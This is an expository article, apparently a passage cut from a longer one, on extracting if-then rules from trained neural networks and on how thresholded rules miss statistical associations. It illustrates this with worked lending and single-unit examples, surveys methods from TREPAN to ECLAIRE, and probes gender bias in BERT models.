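# Logical rule extraction from neural networks and the statistical associations it misses

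## Rules, statistical associations and trained networks

Rule extraction is a family of methods for describing a trained neural network in if-then statements that a person can read. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using examples, and inspecting those numbers doesn't show why the network refused a loan. A loan officer can read a rule such as "If the applicant has a steady income and a clean payment record, the network approves", and the applicant can dispute it. But networks also learn tendencies, such as slightly favouring people who own their home. A few if-then statements may match the network's answers for most applicants and still omit this tendency entirely.

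### What a trained network computes

Mathematically, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input features (such as an income, an age or the brightness of a pixel), and returns another list. It computes the output through layers of simple units. As *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines them, each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by constants called weights, adds the products and another constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A unit with inputs y₁ to yₖ therefore computes σ(w₁y₁ + … + wₖyₖ + b), where σ is the activation function. One popular activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

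Training sets the weights and biases without anyone writing a rule. The designer picks a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the true answers in a set of examples. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes how an algorithm then works backwards through the layers, changing the weights and biases a little at a time to reduce the loss.

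Even small neural networks are hard to interpret. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) used a network with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and two outputs on medical data. With ten input features, this network has 864 weights.

In a network that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function commonly turns these scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores z₁ and z₂, class 1 gets the probability e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂), and the two probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities are the network's estimates, and it can assign a high probability to the wrong class. Language models produce the same kind of output on a larger scale. They take in text and return a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or a piece of one (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions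 of Attention Features in Transformers*).

Turning a network's probability into a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. The answer is yes if the probability is above the threshold, and no otherwise. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, distinguishes estimating the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is 0.5, so estimates of 0.06 and 0.9583 become "no" and "yes". Doctors who fear missing a tumour will want a much lower threshold, and in an insurance example from scikit-learn the best one is around 0.02. Moving the threshold changes the answers but not the network's probabilities.

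### Rules and associations

A rule is a statement of the form "if the input meets these conditions, the network gives this output". Wurm writes it as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where N is the network, φ depends only on the input x, and ψ depends only on the output. The rule applies to the network if the implication is true for every possible x. A single input that meets the conditions but gets a different output refutes the rule, so an implication that is true for only 90 percent of inputs is not a rule in this sense.

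A statistical association is the difference between the probability of an output when a feature is present and its probability when the feature is absent: P(output | feature) − P(output | no feature). It can be large, small or zero, and no single case refutes it.

An invented lending network shows both. It has three yes-or-no features, and the eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Steady income | Clean record | Owns home | Probability of "approve" | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Answer at threshold 0.7 |
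|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.95 | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 0.85 | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 0.60 | approve | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0.55 | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 0.45 | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0.20 | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | 0.10 | refuse | refuse |

The rule "If steady income and clean record, approve" applies to this network at either threshold. "If owns home, approve" does not apply at 0.5 because of a single row, the home owner with no steady income and a blemished record, who gets only 0.20. Home ownership is still associated with approval when that row is included. Home owners get an average probability of 0.575 and everyone else gets 0.45, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

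The network's probabilities favor home owners by 12.5 points, but the gap in approvals depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the network approves three of the four kinds of home owner and one of the four kinds of non-owner, a gap of 50 points. At 0.7, it approves one kind in each group, so the gap is zero even though the probabilities are unchanged and still favor home owners.

An association also depends on the mix of applicants, unlike a rule that holds for every input. If home owners were more likely than other applicants to have both a steady income and a clean record, they would be approved more often at a threshold of 0.7, even though home ownership does not affect the decision at that threshold.

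### The languages in which people write rules

Conditions in a rule combine through a few connectives. A conjunction ("and") is true when all its parts are true, a disjunction ("or") when at least one is, and a negation ("not") reverses what it applies to. At a threshold of 0.5 the lending network approves exactly when an applicant has at least two of the three features. Three rules cover the approvals:

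- if steady income and clean record, approve;
- if steady income and owns home, approve;
- if clean record and owns home, approve.

All of them are Horn rules. A Horn rule joins its conditions by "and" and concludes a single fact, or else a contradiction, which is the logician's way of saying that the conditions never occur together. Computers reason quickly with Horn rules, and that is much of their appeal, but the form is narrow. The lending network refuses an applicant who has a steady income and nothing else, and the three rules above do not exclude approving that person. To exclude it one needs something like "if the network approves, the applicant has a clean record or owns a home". The conclusion there is a disjunction, so the statement is not a Horn rule. (In this small case a default answer, "otherwise refuse", repairs the damage.)

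Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* that a network can in principle represent any formula built from "and", "or" and "not", but is very unlikely to match a set of Horn rules exactly. They therefore aim for the Horn envelope, the smallest set of Horn rules that implies every Horn rule the network obeys. For the lending network at 0.5, the envelope consists of the three rules in the list and does not cover the refusals.

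Two other common forms are the decision tree and the rule list. A decision tree tests one condition at each branching point and gives an output at each endpoint, or leaf. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, attribute its appeal to how easily a reader can trace the path to any answer. A rule list, which Rivest (1987) studied as a "decision list" in *Learning Decision Lists*, is a chain of "if", "else if" and "else" in which the first rule whose conditions hold determines the output. One such list for the lending network is: if steady income and clean record, approve; else if neither, refuse; else if owns home, approve; else refuse. Writing out each path to a leaf as a rule converts a tree into a list, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains.

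Rule extraction can lose information about a network first when it thresholds the output, and again when it expresses the result in a limited rule language. Kodavanti and colleagues reduce the network's output to a 0 or a 1 and then search for rules that reproduce it, so the search treats a patient at 0.51 the same as a patient at 0.99. Some methods fit the probabilities instead, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe the class label alone as the standard target for decision trees.

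A richer language does not solve the second problem, because people stop understanding long rule sets. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a reader's grasp of the model drops steeply as the number of conditions grows. When Kodavanti and colleagues searched only for agreement with the network, their rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the medical dataset and how they split it. When they also rewarded brevity, the averages fell to between 1.5 and 14. People can read a rule set with one or two conditions, but it may no longer describe a network with hundreds of weights.

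### Why people want rules

Most of the demand for rule extraction comes from fields where someone has to answer for a decision. Kodavanti and colleagues argue that clinicians need a fixed set of rules they can audit across the whole patient population, which a fresh explanation for each patient does not provide. Experts can also edit a bad rule, which is hardly possible with a network weight. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, add that rules could help engineers find the cause of a failure and help scientists identify patterns that a network may have found in genomic data but that nobody has yet described.

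An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must get an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

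An if-then rule comes close to what the Court had in mind because it names the conditions, so the customer knows which one to contest. But the Court also asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied". An extracted rule that gives the same answer as the network for most customers may not describe how the network decided this customer's case.

### From small networks to language models

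Extracting rules from neural networks predates the current interest in explaining AI. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and dated the earliest method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. The field then shrank, possibly because interest in neural networks declined, but it has revived in recent years. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces the early work from Gallant, whose networks had units that represented conjunctions, to Towell and Shavlik, who extracted rules from the weights. The datasets were small, and a typical one was Iris, a table of flower measurements.

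Recent work applies rule extraction to much larger systems. Geng and colleagues extracted a rule from ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, in which the network labels a picture a dog when it detects a nose, legs and ears. Another method produces the rule "bedroom" if there is a bed and a pillow but no sink. Ozaki and colleagues extracted decision trees from BERT-family language models to look for gender bias about occupations.

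Friedman and colleagues described the internal signals of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in terms of patterns in the text. For example, the name of a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely as the next word. They call this a rule, but by the definitions above it is closer to an association, because it raises the probability of an output without fixing it.

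A rule set extracted from a neural network typically agrees with the network on most of the inputs tested. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* treats the remaining disagreement as irreducible for methods that approximate a network after training. How much the disagreement matters depends on which inputs it affects, and one of the breast cancer experiments by Kodavanti and colleagues shows how a high score can mislead. On test cases resembling the training data, the network was always right and the short rule sets were right 94.7 percent of the time, so the two agreed on 94.7 percent of cases. On cases with extreme measurements, which the network had not met in training, the rules were right 92.5 percent of the time and the network only 75.9 percent, so they must have disagreed on at least 16 percent of cases. Kodavanti and colleagues present this as good news for diagnosis, which it is,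 but it also means the rules described the network less accurately on these cases. The 94.7 percent agreement did not indicate that this would happen.

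## How rules are read out of a trained network

There are two main ways to extract rules from a trained network. Decompositional methods require access to the weights, which they use to find the sets of inputs that switch on each unit. They write these sets down as rules and chain the rules together layer by layer. Pedagogical methods only require the ability to run the network. They feed it inputs, record the outputs, and fit a tree or a rule list to the record.

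### Reading a single unit

Take a unit with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1. The unit fires, meaning that its output is close to 1, when 4a + 3b + 3c − 2d exceeds 4.5. Researchers usually call the 4.5 the unit's bias, the amount that the weighted inputs have to exceed. (In the formula given earlier, which adds the bias, it would be −4.5.)

| Which of a, b, c are on | Sum with d off | Sum with d on |
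|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2 |
| a | 4 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 1 |
| a, b | 7 (fires) | 5 (fires) |
| a, c | 7 (fires) | 5 (fires) |
| b, c | 6 (fires) | 4 |
| a, b, c | 10 (fires) | 8 (fires) |

The unit fires on seven of the 16 possible inputs, and three rules describe it exactly:

- if a and b, the unit fires;
- if a and c, the unit fires;
- if b and c and not d, the unit fires.

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a search that finds such rules, called the subset method. It first collects the sets of positive weights whose sum exceeds the bias. Here those are a and b (7), a and c (7), and b and c (6). The sum of all three also exceeds the bias, but any input with all three on already meets a shorter rule. For each set, the search then looks for negative weights large enough to bring the sum back below the bias. The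 pair a and b exceeds the bias by 2.5 and d subtracts only 2, so d can't stop the unit from firing. The pair b and c exceeds it by only 1.5, so d can stop the unit from firing, and the third rule must include "not d".

To extract rules from a whole network, the method runs the search on every hidden and output unit. The rules for an output unit contain hidden units, so the method replaces each hidden unit with the conditions that switch it on until only input features remain. For example, if a were a hidden unit that fires on "e or f", the rule "a and b" would become two rules, "e and b" and "f and b".

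A full search is impractical for large units because a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets, which is 16 for the unit above and about 10¹⁵ for a unit with 50 inputs. Everyone who implemented the method therefore cut the search short. Towell and Shavlik limited how many sets it could return for each unit, and chose limits that gave about 300 rules for each of their two DNA-analysis tasks. Matching the network more closely would have taken many more rules.

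### M-of-N extraction

Many of those 300 rules were variations on a theme. Several rules of the form "these three inputs", "these other three inputs" and so on often amounted to "any three of these four". Towell and Shavlik therefore designed a second method that looks for M-of-N rules directly. Its premise is that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of them that are on matters. The method has six steps:

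1. Group the weights coming into each unit, merging groups until none are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group.
3. Delete any group that cannot change whether the unit fires, or that never does so on the training examples.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases.
5. Write each unit as a rule: it fires if the weighted sum exceeds the bias.
6. Where possible, restate that sum as "at least M of these N".

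Averaging the weights within each group works very well when the groups are clear. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a unit that has three weights near 6, four weights near 1 and a bias of 10.9. After averaging, the weights are 6.1 and 1.1. One heavy input plus all four light ones totals 10.5, still below the bias, but two heavy inputs alone total 12.2 and exceed it. The light inputs therefore never make a difference, and the rule "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs" describes the unit exactly.

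The worked unit's weights of 4 and 3 differ by more than 0.25, so the method as stated keeps them in separate groups and leaves the rule as a weighted sum. But dividing all the weights and the bias by five does not change how an on-or-off unit behaves. The weights become 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4, and the first three merge. Their average on the original scale is 3⅓. Any two of them now add up to 6⅔, and subtracting 2 for d leaves 4⅔, which is still above 4.5. After averaging, d can never change the outcome, so step 3 deletes it. The resulting rule is "if at least 2 of a, b and c, the unit fires".

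This rule agrees with the unit on 15 of the 16 inputs, a fidelity of 93.75 percent if all inputs are equally common. The exception is the input with b, c and d on and a off, where the sum is 4 and the unit doesn't fire, but the rule predicts that it does.

The statistical associations change much more than that figure suggests:

| Input | Change in how often the unit fires when the input is on | Change according to the M-of-N rule |
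|---|---|---|
| a | +62.5 points | +50 points |
| b | +37.5 points | +50 points |
| c | +37.5 points | +50 points |
| d | −12.5 points | 0 |

The rule is right on 15 of the 16 inputs but wrong about all four associations. Grouping the weights discarded the extra influence of a and the small influence of d. Towell and Shavlik knew about this kind of loss, and they attributed most disagreements between the rules and the network to the combined effect of many light connections, each too small to appear in a rule. They saw no way to limit such disagreements in a network of reasonable complexity except by copying each unit and its connections in full.

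In Towell and Shavlik's experiments, M-of-N extraction turned a network of about 3,000 connections into a page of rules for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene. Half of the rules for the two DNA regions involved are still weighted sums with a cut-off, so they are rules only in a loose sense. On test examples, the rules made no more errors than the network. Towell and Shavlik suggest that simplifying the network removed some of its overfitting, the quirks it had picked up from the particular training examples. They measured errors but not fidelity, so it is unknown how often the rules and the network agreed on individual cases.

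The method also benefited from starting with networks made by KBANN, a program that builds a network from rules written by experts and then trains it. Each hidden unit therefore began with a known meaning, and Towell and Shavlik found that training usually preserved it. Nearly all other networks start with random weights, and they state that such networks violate the method's assumptions.

### Querying the network

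TREPAN, the best-known early program of the second kind, makes no assumptions about what is inside the network. Craven and Shavlik presented it in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The program runs the training examples through the network, replaces their labels with the network's outputs, and grows a decision tree to predict those outputs.

An ordinary tree-learning program has very few examples left at the lowest branches, because each split divides the data. TREPAN can generate more by drawing a random value for every feature, within the conditions on the path so far, and recording the network's output. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, before choosing a test at any branching point. They also allowed M-of-N tests, which TREPAN builds by starting with the single feature that best separates the network's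 outputs and adding features as long as that helps.

TREPAN extends the tree at the unfinished branch where it estimates that the tree and the network disagree on the most inputs. To get this estimate, it multiplies the share of all inputs that reach the branch by the share of those on which the two disagree. A branch ends when TREPAN is confident that the network gives the same answer for at least 95 percent of the inputs that reach that branch. In the experiments, the whole tree stopped growing at 15 tests.

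When all 16 inputs to the worked unit are equally common, this search picks "at least 2 of a, b and c" as its first test. Eight inputs pass, and the unit fires on seven of them, or 87.5 percent. This is below the required 95 percent, so the tree keeps growing, and two more tests (is a on, and if not, is d on?) make it exact. If the one input that passes without making the unit fire accounted for only 3 percent of the cases that pass the first test, TREPAN could end the branch there. The tree would then leave out d, as the M-of-N rule did.

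TREPAN invents examples by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so correlations between features disappear. If nearly all applicants with a steady income also have a clean record, TREPAN will still generate many with one and not the other. These examples help show how the network treats unusual people, but TREPAN uses part of its limited number of tests on combinations of features that hardly ever occur.

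Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and measured fidelity, the share of held-back examples on which the tree agreed with the network. Fidelity was 95.9 percent for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, 94.1 percent for heart disease, 92.4 percent for finding protein-coding DNA and 85.7 percent for promoters. The trees had 9 to 12 tests on average. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. On heart disease, TREPAN's trees were 81.8 percent accurate, compared with 71.0 percent for C4.5's and 84.5 percent for the network itself. This was a strong result for 1995, but the promoter trees still disagreed with the network in one case out of seven. Allowing more tests was the obvious remedy, but it would have made the trees bigger and harder to read.

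Later researchers kept the idea and refined the querying. Blum and colleagues use queries to learn Horn rules, and Ozaki and colleagues add guarantees about how many examples are enough.

### What goes wrong in deep networks

Weight-based extraction is harder when a network has several hidden layers, partly because it assumes that every input to a unit is either on or off. Suppose that a and b in the worked unit are outputs of earlier units, with a at 1, b at 0.2 and the other two inputs at 0. The sum is 4.6, so the unit fires. But if b is rounded down to "off", the exact rules from the table predict that the unit does not fire.

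Older networks used S-shaped activation functions that level off at 0 and 1, and Towell and Shavlik could steepen the curve to make it safer to round each unit's output to 0 or 1. The ReLU has no upper limit, so an active unit may output 0.2 or 20, and describing it only as "on" leaves out most of what the next layer receives.

DeepRED and its successor REM-D, two methods for networks of any depth, avoid rounding by allowing conditions such as "hidden unit 7 exceeds 0.3". They fit decision trees between neighbouring layers and then substitute backwards from the output to the input. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the number of rules grows so quickly. Suppose a rule has three conditions on hidden units, and the layer below can satisfy each condition in three ways. Writing out every combination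 gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. If each of those ways has three conditions, the new rules have up to nine conditions each. If the next layer down can also satisfy each condition in three ways, each rule becomes up to 3⁹ = 19,683 rules, for a total of up to 531,441.

Many combinations contradict themselves and drop out, but too many remain. A version of DeepRED produced 9,150 rules on average for an artificial task that depends on only two features, and the number varied widely between runs. For a task that involved recognising 26 letters, it produced 16,200 rules that agreed with the network 4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

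### Exact translation

In a ReLU network, each unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged, so for any given set of active units, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the input features. An exact method can therefore divide the possible inputs into regions, one for each pattern of active units, and write down the weighted sum for each.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules from networks with categorical inputs. Its example is a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The network has two hidden units, and the output is "ripe" if their outputs add up to at least 1. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, which simplifies the sums. Both hidden units output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other tomato. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules,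 "if red and medium, ripe" and "if red and big, ripe", with "not ripe" as the default.

NN2Rules finds every such rule, and the list gives the same answer as the network for every possible input. This requires the user to sort numerical features such as age into a few bins before training, so that the network receives the same value for every age in a bin. The hidden units must also be ReLUs, or S-shaped units treated as either on or off. The list reproduces only the network's yes-or-no answer at a threshold of 0.5, not the probability.

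Lal and Mithal applied it to networks with nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next. They also made a shorter version of each list by deleting the rules that no training example met.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, exact list | Rules, short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
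| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The method produced 12,802 rules for the income data, too many for anyone to read. The data contained only 1,793 different training examples with a positive answer, so listing those would have taken about a seventh of the space. Part of the length is an artefact of the method, which always considers features in the same order and so splits some broad rules into several narrow ones.

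The short lists seem like a good compromise except on the cases that the network got wrong, shown in the last column. On the Cars data, deleting 19 rules that seemed to have no effect lowered fidelity to 94.5 percent overall and to about 50 percent on those cases. There were few such cases (3.8 percent of the Cars test data and 1.2 percent for Nursery), so the exact figures for them are unreliable. A drop is plausible, though, because networks tend to go wrong on unusual inputs, and the rules for unusual inputs are the ones that no training example supports. Someone debugging the network would want those rules.

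*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) presents EC-DT, a method for numerical features. It turns the network into a decision tree with one test per hidden unit, which checks whether that unit's weighted sum is above zero. A network with ten hidden units has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers, and most are self-contradictory. Across 20 tasks, the average number of rules remaining ranged from about 10 to 280, and the rules matched the network on every test case.

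The number of rules looks manageable, but each rule contains 9 to 11 inequalities, and each inequality can involve every feature. In one task, the network decided whether a patch of a photograph shows human skin, given its levels of red, green and blue. An ordinary tree fitted to the network's answers agreed with the network 91.9 percent of the time, with 48 rules like "if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231, the patch is skin". The corresponding EC-DT rule has eleven inequalities, and the first requires −0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red to exceed −5.23. This rule is correct but hardly more readable than the network's weights.

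EC-DT also slows sharply as the network grows. It took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for one with 20 and almost 24 days for one with 30, so fully translating a much larger network is impractical. For a single input, however, Nguyen and colleagues can extract only the rule that applies, without building the rest of the tree. This took 0.0035 seconds on average. An applicant who wants to know about one refusal could get an exact rule almost at once, although it would be a page of inequalities.

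### ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave up exactness to handle bigger networks. Their method, ECLAIRE, works on one hidden layer at a time:

1. Run the training examples through the network, and record the outputs of the layer's units along with the network's final answer.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the answer from those outputs, and turn it into rules about hidden units.
3. For each of these rules, mark which training examples meet all of its conditions.
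4. Fit a second tree that predicts the marks from the original input features. Each branch that ends in "meets the conditions" becomes a rule about the input.

The third step prevents the explosion because ECLAIRE replaces all the conditions of a rule at once, while DeepRED replaces them one by one and has to multiply out the combinations. If two rules about hidden units have 10 and 15 replacements, ECLAIRE produces 25 rules. It then pools the rules from all layers and takes a vote when several apply to the same input. Each rule is therefore one vote for an output, which other rules may outvote, rather than a statement of what the network outputs whenever the rule's conditions hold.

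The fairest comparison is with a plain tree that learns from the network's answers to the training examples and never looks inside. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran both:

| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules | Plain tree: fidelity | Plain tree: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial two-feature task | 91.4% | 87 | 53.0% | 1 |
| Breast cancer, first task | 94.7% | 48 | 93.0% | 22 |
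| Breast cancer, second task | 89.4% | 30 | 89.3% | 13 |
| Telescope data (MAGIC) | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Particle detector (MiniBooNE) | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| 26 letters | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

ECLAIRE wins easily on the artificial task, where the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two features is above one half. Neither feature alone is associated with the answer, so a program that looks for the best single feature finds nothing to start with. ECLAIRE does better because it can use the network's hidden units, which have already combined the two features.

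On the four real tasks with two possible answers, looking inside the network raised fidelity by between 0.1 and 2 percentage points and at least doubled the number of rules. On the particle detector task, it gained half a percentage point but needed ten times as many rules and took 49 minutes instead of a minute and a half. The plain tree did better on the letters task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with 26 classes, too few examples meet each intermediate rule for the second tree to learn from. Adding the original features as if they were another layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7 percent but produced 1,842 rules.

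This weakens the case for reading the weights. It helps when the network relies on combinations that a tree can't find by itself. Otherwise the plain tree comes close and is much shorter. The largest network here had 248 hidden units, so these results are weak evidence about networks of the size that companies now build.

### Networks built to be read

One can also restrict a network from the start so that its units are logical operations. KBANN was a mild form of this. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (September 2026) takes the idea much further.

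In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can be partly true, with a value anywhere from 0 to 1. "Not x" has the value 1 − x, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y). A unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and an output cut off at 0 and 1 computes "and" if its bias is −1 and "or" if its bias is 0. Changing an input's weight to −1 and adding 1 to the bias negates that input. If every unit has this form, one can translate the network unit by unit into a formula that computes the same function.

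This form is too narrow for the unit in the worked example, which has weights of 4, 3, 3 and −2. Even "at least 2 of a, b and c" does not fit, because it is neither an "and" nor an "or" and requires a longer formula.

Carlos Leandro, the paper's author, offers such networks as a way around the fidelity gap mentioned earlier, which he calls irreducible. That description fits M-of-N extraction and the other early methods he cites, which approximate the trained network, but it is too strong in general. NN2Rules and EC-DT also start from a trained network and leave no gap, although the rule sets they produce are too long or too intricate to read.

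Łukasiewicz networks avoid the fidelity gap only if training leaves their weights at exactly −1, 0 or 1, and ordinary training produces fractions. Leandro tried three ways of forcing whole numbers. One can produce units that translate exactly into logic, but it reached whole numbers in all ten runs on one dataset and in none of the ten on another. The other two always reach whole numbers but may leave units that are neither "and" nor "or". Leandro replaces those units with the closest available formula, which reintroduces the fidelity gap. Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help somewhat. The unit that combines the two has two weights of 1 by design, so it is always an "and" or an "or" once its bias settles at −1 or 0. The units inside the layer are not guaranteed to be either.

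Accuracy suffers badly, with average scores ranging from 47 to 71 percent depending on the dataset and the training method. On the Cleveland heart disease data, the best of the three methods averaged 60.7 percent. Craven and Shavlik had used the same 303 patients in 1995, when their unrestricted network scored 84.5 percent and the tree they extracted from it scored 81.8 percent. The two studies prepared and divided the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* presents one readable heart disease formula with five features and an accuracy of 85 percent. However, the training method behind it scored 60.0 percent in all ten of the main runs, so the formula must come from a different run and shows what is possible more than what is typical.

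By Leandro's count, only one formula in all the experiments was exact throughout. It came from MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying imaginary robots, and it amounts to "the robot belongs to the class unless it has a certain body shape or a certain jacket colour". It is right for 97.2 percent of test cases. Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8 percent to noisy labels, but a missing clause seems likelier. As the task is usually stated, robots with a green jacket and a sword also belong, whatever their body shape, and the robots that qualify only in this way make up 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8 percent. The formula matches its network perfectly, but the network never learned that clause.

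## What is lost when a tendency becomes a yes-or-no rule

Suppose two language models fill a gap with "he" or "she" in sentences about people at work. The first gives "she" a probability of 51 percent for nurses and 49 percent for everyone else. The second gives it 99 percent for nurses and 1 percent for everyone else. At a threshold of 0.5, both models yield the same rule set, which predicts "she" for nurses and "he" for everyone else. The rule set has perfect fidelity to both models, but the statistical association between nursing and "she" is 2 percentage points in the first model and 98 in the second.

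If a program always takes the most likely word, the two models produce identical text and the rule set describes both completely. Chatbots usually sample instead, drawing each word at random according to its probability. In 1,000 sampled sentences about nurses, the first model would write "she" about 510 times and the second about 990 times. In 1,000 sentences about engineers, the figures would be about 490 and 10. The stereotype would be obvious in the second model's text, but the first model's gap of 20 sentences in 1,000 would be hard to tell from chance.

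Many systems have a setting called the temperature that allows for behavior between these two ways of choosing words. The system divides each word's score by the temperature T before applying the softmax function. For two words, this raises their odds to the power 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.2, the first model's odds of 51 to 49 become (51/49)⁵, or about 1.22 to 1, so the probability of "she" for nurses rises to 55 percent. It approaches the 100 percent that the rule implies only as the temperature approaches zero.

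Preferences as slight as the first model's do occur. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the logarithm of the probability of "doctor" was −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a". For "nurse" the values were −8.99 and −8.97. "Doctor" was about 5 percent more likely after "he", and "nurse" about 2 percent more likely after "she". If such a model began equally many sentences with each pronoun, 51.2 percent of its sentences about doctors would use "he" and 50.5 percent of those about nurses would use "she". The rules "if doctor, 'he'" and "if nurse, 'she'" would get the direction of both preferences right but greatly exaggerate their size. Lu and colleagues avoided this by measuring bias as the average difference in score between sentences that differ only in their gendered words.

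### Probing four language models

Blum and colleagues measured the same kind of preference in four real language models, BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, and then extracted Horn rules from them, so the two descriptions can be compared. These models date from 2018 and 2019 and fill in a hidden word instead of continuing a text.

They began with template probing, in which researchers write a sentence with slots, vary what goes into the slots, and record the model's probabilities. Their template was "___ was born [year] in [continent] and is a [occupation]", and the model had to supply the first word. To fill the slots, they took every person listed in Wikidata, a free public database, under one of the 60 occupations that an earlier study had identified as the most gender-biased in BERT-base. They replaced each person's nationality with a continent and each birth year with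 one of five periods.

One of these people was a male nurse born in Germany in 1905. The sentence about him placed his birth "between 1892 and 1934 in Europe", and the model gave "She" a probability of 0.786 and "He" 0.070. The bias score for a sentence is p(He) − p(She), which is −0.716 here, and an occupation's score is the average over everyone in the sample with that occupation. An average near zero means either that the model's preference is weak or that opposite preferences cancel out. Like other statistical associations, an occupation's score also depends on who is in the sample, in this case people with an entry in Wikidata.

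For the rule extraction, Blum and colleagues picked ten occupations with a clear gender lean and enough data. The models leaned towards "he" for priests, footballers, bankers, lawyers, mathematicians and diplomats, and towards "she" for nurses, dancers, singers and fashion designers.

### Extracting the rules with queries

The extraction method comes from exact learning, in which an algorithm has to identify an unknown formula by making queries. A membership query submits one case and returns "yes" if the formula allows it and "no" if it doesn't. An equivalence query submits a complete set of rules and returns "yes" if they are equivalent to the formula. If they aren't, it returns a counterexample, which is a case where the rules and the formula disagree.

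Blum and colleagues described each case with 26 yes-or-no features: five periods, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. At most one feature in each group can be on. To answer a membership query, the program writes the case as a sentence with the pronoun left blank, using "unknown" for any missing period, place or occupation. The model fills in the pronoun, and the program checks whether it matches the case's gender. The male nurse from Germany gets a "no" because the model scored "She" higher than "He".

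He would also have got a "no" if the probabilities had been 0.43 and 0.42. The threshold loss happens at this step because the algorithm receives only "yes" or "no" and cannot recover the probabilities later.

Equivalence queries are harder because a network can't check whether a rule set matches it. The only certain way to answer one is to compare the rules with the network on every possible case. Blum and colleagues instead tested each rule set on a random batch of cases. If the rules and the network gave different answers on a case, it became the counterexample. If there was no such case, the algorithm accepted the rules, which could still be wrong about rare cases.

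An invented run shows how rules emerge:

1. The algorithm starts with no rules, so it allows every case.
2. A batch contains a male nurse born in Europe between 1951 and 1970, and the model prefers "She". The algorithm adds the rule "if male, nurse, Europe and 1951–1970, contradiction".
3. A later batch contains a male nurse born in Asia after 1970, and the model again prefers "She". The two cases have only "male" and "nurse" in common. The algorithm submits a male nurse of unknown period and place as a membership query, gets another "no", and shortens the rule to "if male and nurse, contradiction".
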